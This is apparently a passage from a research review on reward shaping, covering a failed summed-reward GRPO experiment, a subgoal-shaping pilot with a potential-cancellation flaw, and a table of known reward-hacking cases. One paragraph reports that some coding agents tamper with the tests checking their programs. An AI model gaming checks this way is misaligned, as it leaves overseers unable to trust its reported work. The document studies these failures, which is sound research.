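Feng and colleagues recorded a failure when they rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference. Training accuracy rose fastest at first, then levelled off below that of ordinary GRPO. They attribute this to the model writing an answer early in its reasoning, which raised both scores. Across five benchmarks, the model trained on the sum averaged 67.5%, and the one trained on the difference averaged 72.0%. The summed reward may have moved the optimum, or training may have settled too early on a poor strategy. Using the summed reward to score the model trained on the difference would help distinguish these explanations.

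### A proposal with its shaping switched off

In August 2026, Hounwanou and colleagues proposed a stricter design in which the language model whose scores serve as Φ also splits the task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current one. They left testing its effect on learning to later experiments.

A small pilot on a six-by-six grid with a key and a door was run without shaping, because scoring the states would have taken about two calls to the language model per step, or weeks of computing on the available hardware. The pilot compared ordinary PPO with an agent that also received the current subgoal, using three runs of 30,000 steps each, though PPO usually needs about 500,000 steps on this task. PPO succeeded in 28.1% of attempts and the agent with subgoals in 9.3%, with wide, overlapping intervals.

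The pilot revealed a fault in the subgoals. The language model wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again", but the software recognised only events such as picking up an object or unlocking a door. The software never marked a subgoal as complete, so the agents stayed on the first one.

The proposed shaping terms also fail to cancel between steps when the subgoal changes, because each term scores both the old and the new state under the old subgoal. Suppose the agent's score reaches 1 when it completes "get the key", and its score for the next subgoal, "open the door", starts at 0.1. The next step then subtracts 0.1 instead of 1, leaving the agent with a surplus of 0.9. If the agent could drop the key and the planner assigned "get the key" again, it could collect this surplus repeatedly. Scoring the new state under the new subgoal would restore the cancellation, as in Devlin and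 Kudenko's method for changing potentials. The pilot could not have exposed this problem, because shaping was off and the agent never completed a subgoal.

### What case records can show

Large AI agents also exploit the way people score their work. For example, some coding agents tamper with the tests meant to check their programs.

None of the studies above examines whether such tampering comes from shaping terms or from the task reward, though the remedy depends on which it is. If a model learned to cheat because a faulty check accepted wrong solutions during training, that check was its task reward, and potential-based shaping would preserve the incentive to cheat. An imperfect proxy can cause this without any shaping, as the theorem on hackable rewards implies. If step rewards caused the cheating, changing their form might help. Training the same model with and without step rewards and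 comparing how often it cheats would show whether they contribute.

For the individual cases, the missing evidence is often a single number or a single comparison.

| Case | Likely kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Moved optimum, or local optimum in policy space | The discount factor and the reward for arriving |
| Soccer agent | Moved optimum | The value of a goal compared with a touch |
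| Boat | Wrong task reward | A decision on whether the score or the race is the task |
| Bonus for forward steps | Moved optimum | The shaped return of an agent that finishes |
| Sum of two answer scores | Moved optimum, or local optimum in policy space | The better model's return under the summed reward |

A single reported case can prove that a failure is possible and, if the report gives the reward, explain how it happened. Reported cases can't show how common the failure is, because people rarely write up a bonus that worked as intended. They probably also overrepresent moved optima, because a boat circling in flames is memorable, while an agent that stalls or learns slowly looks like an ordinary unsuccessful run. None of the cases in the table is a clear false minimum, but this is weak evidence that false minima are rare.

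Studies that report every run give a better idea of how often shaped rewards fail. In Wang and colleagues' nine grid worlds, the rewards that the language model wrote in one go lowered the average success rate in three and raised it in six. In three of those six, the rate stayed below 8%. These figures apply only to the tasks, model and learning algorithm used in the study.
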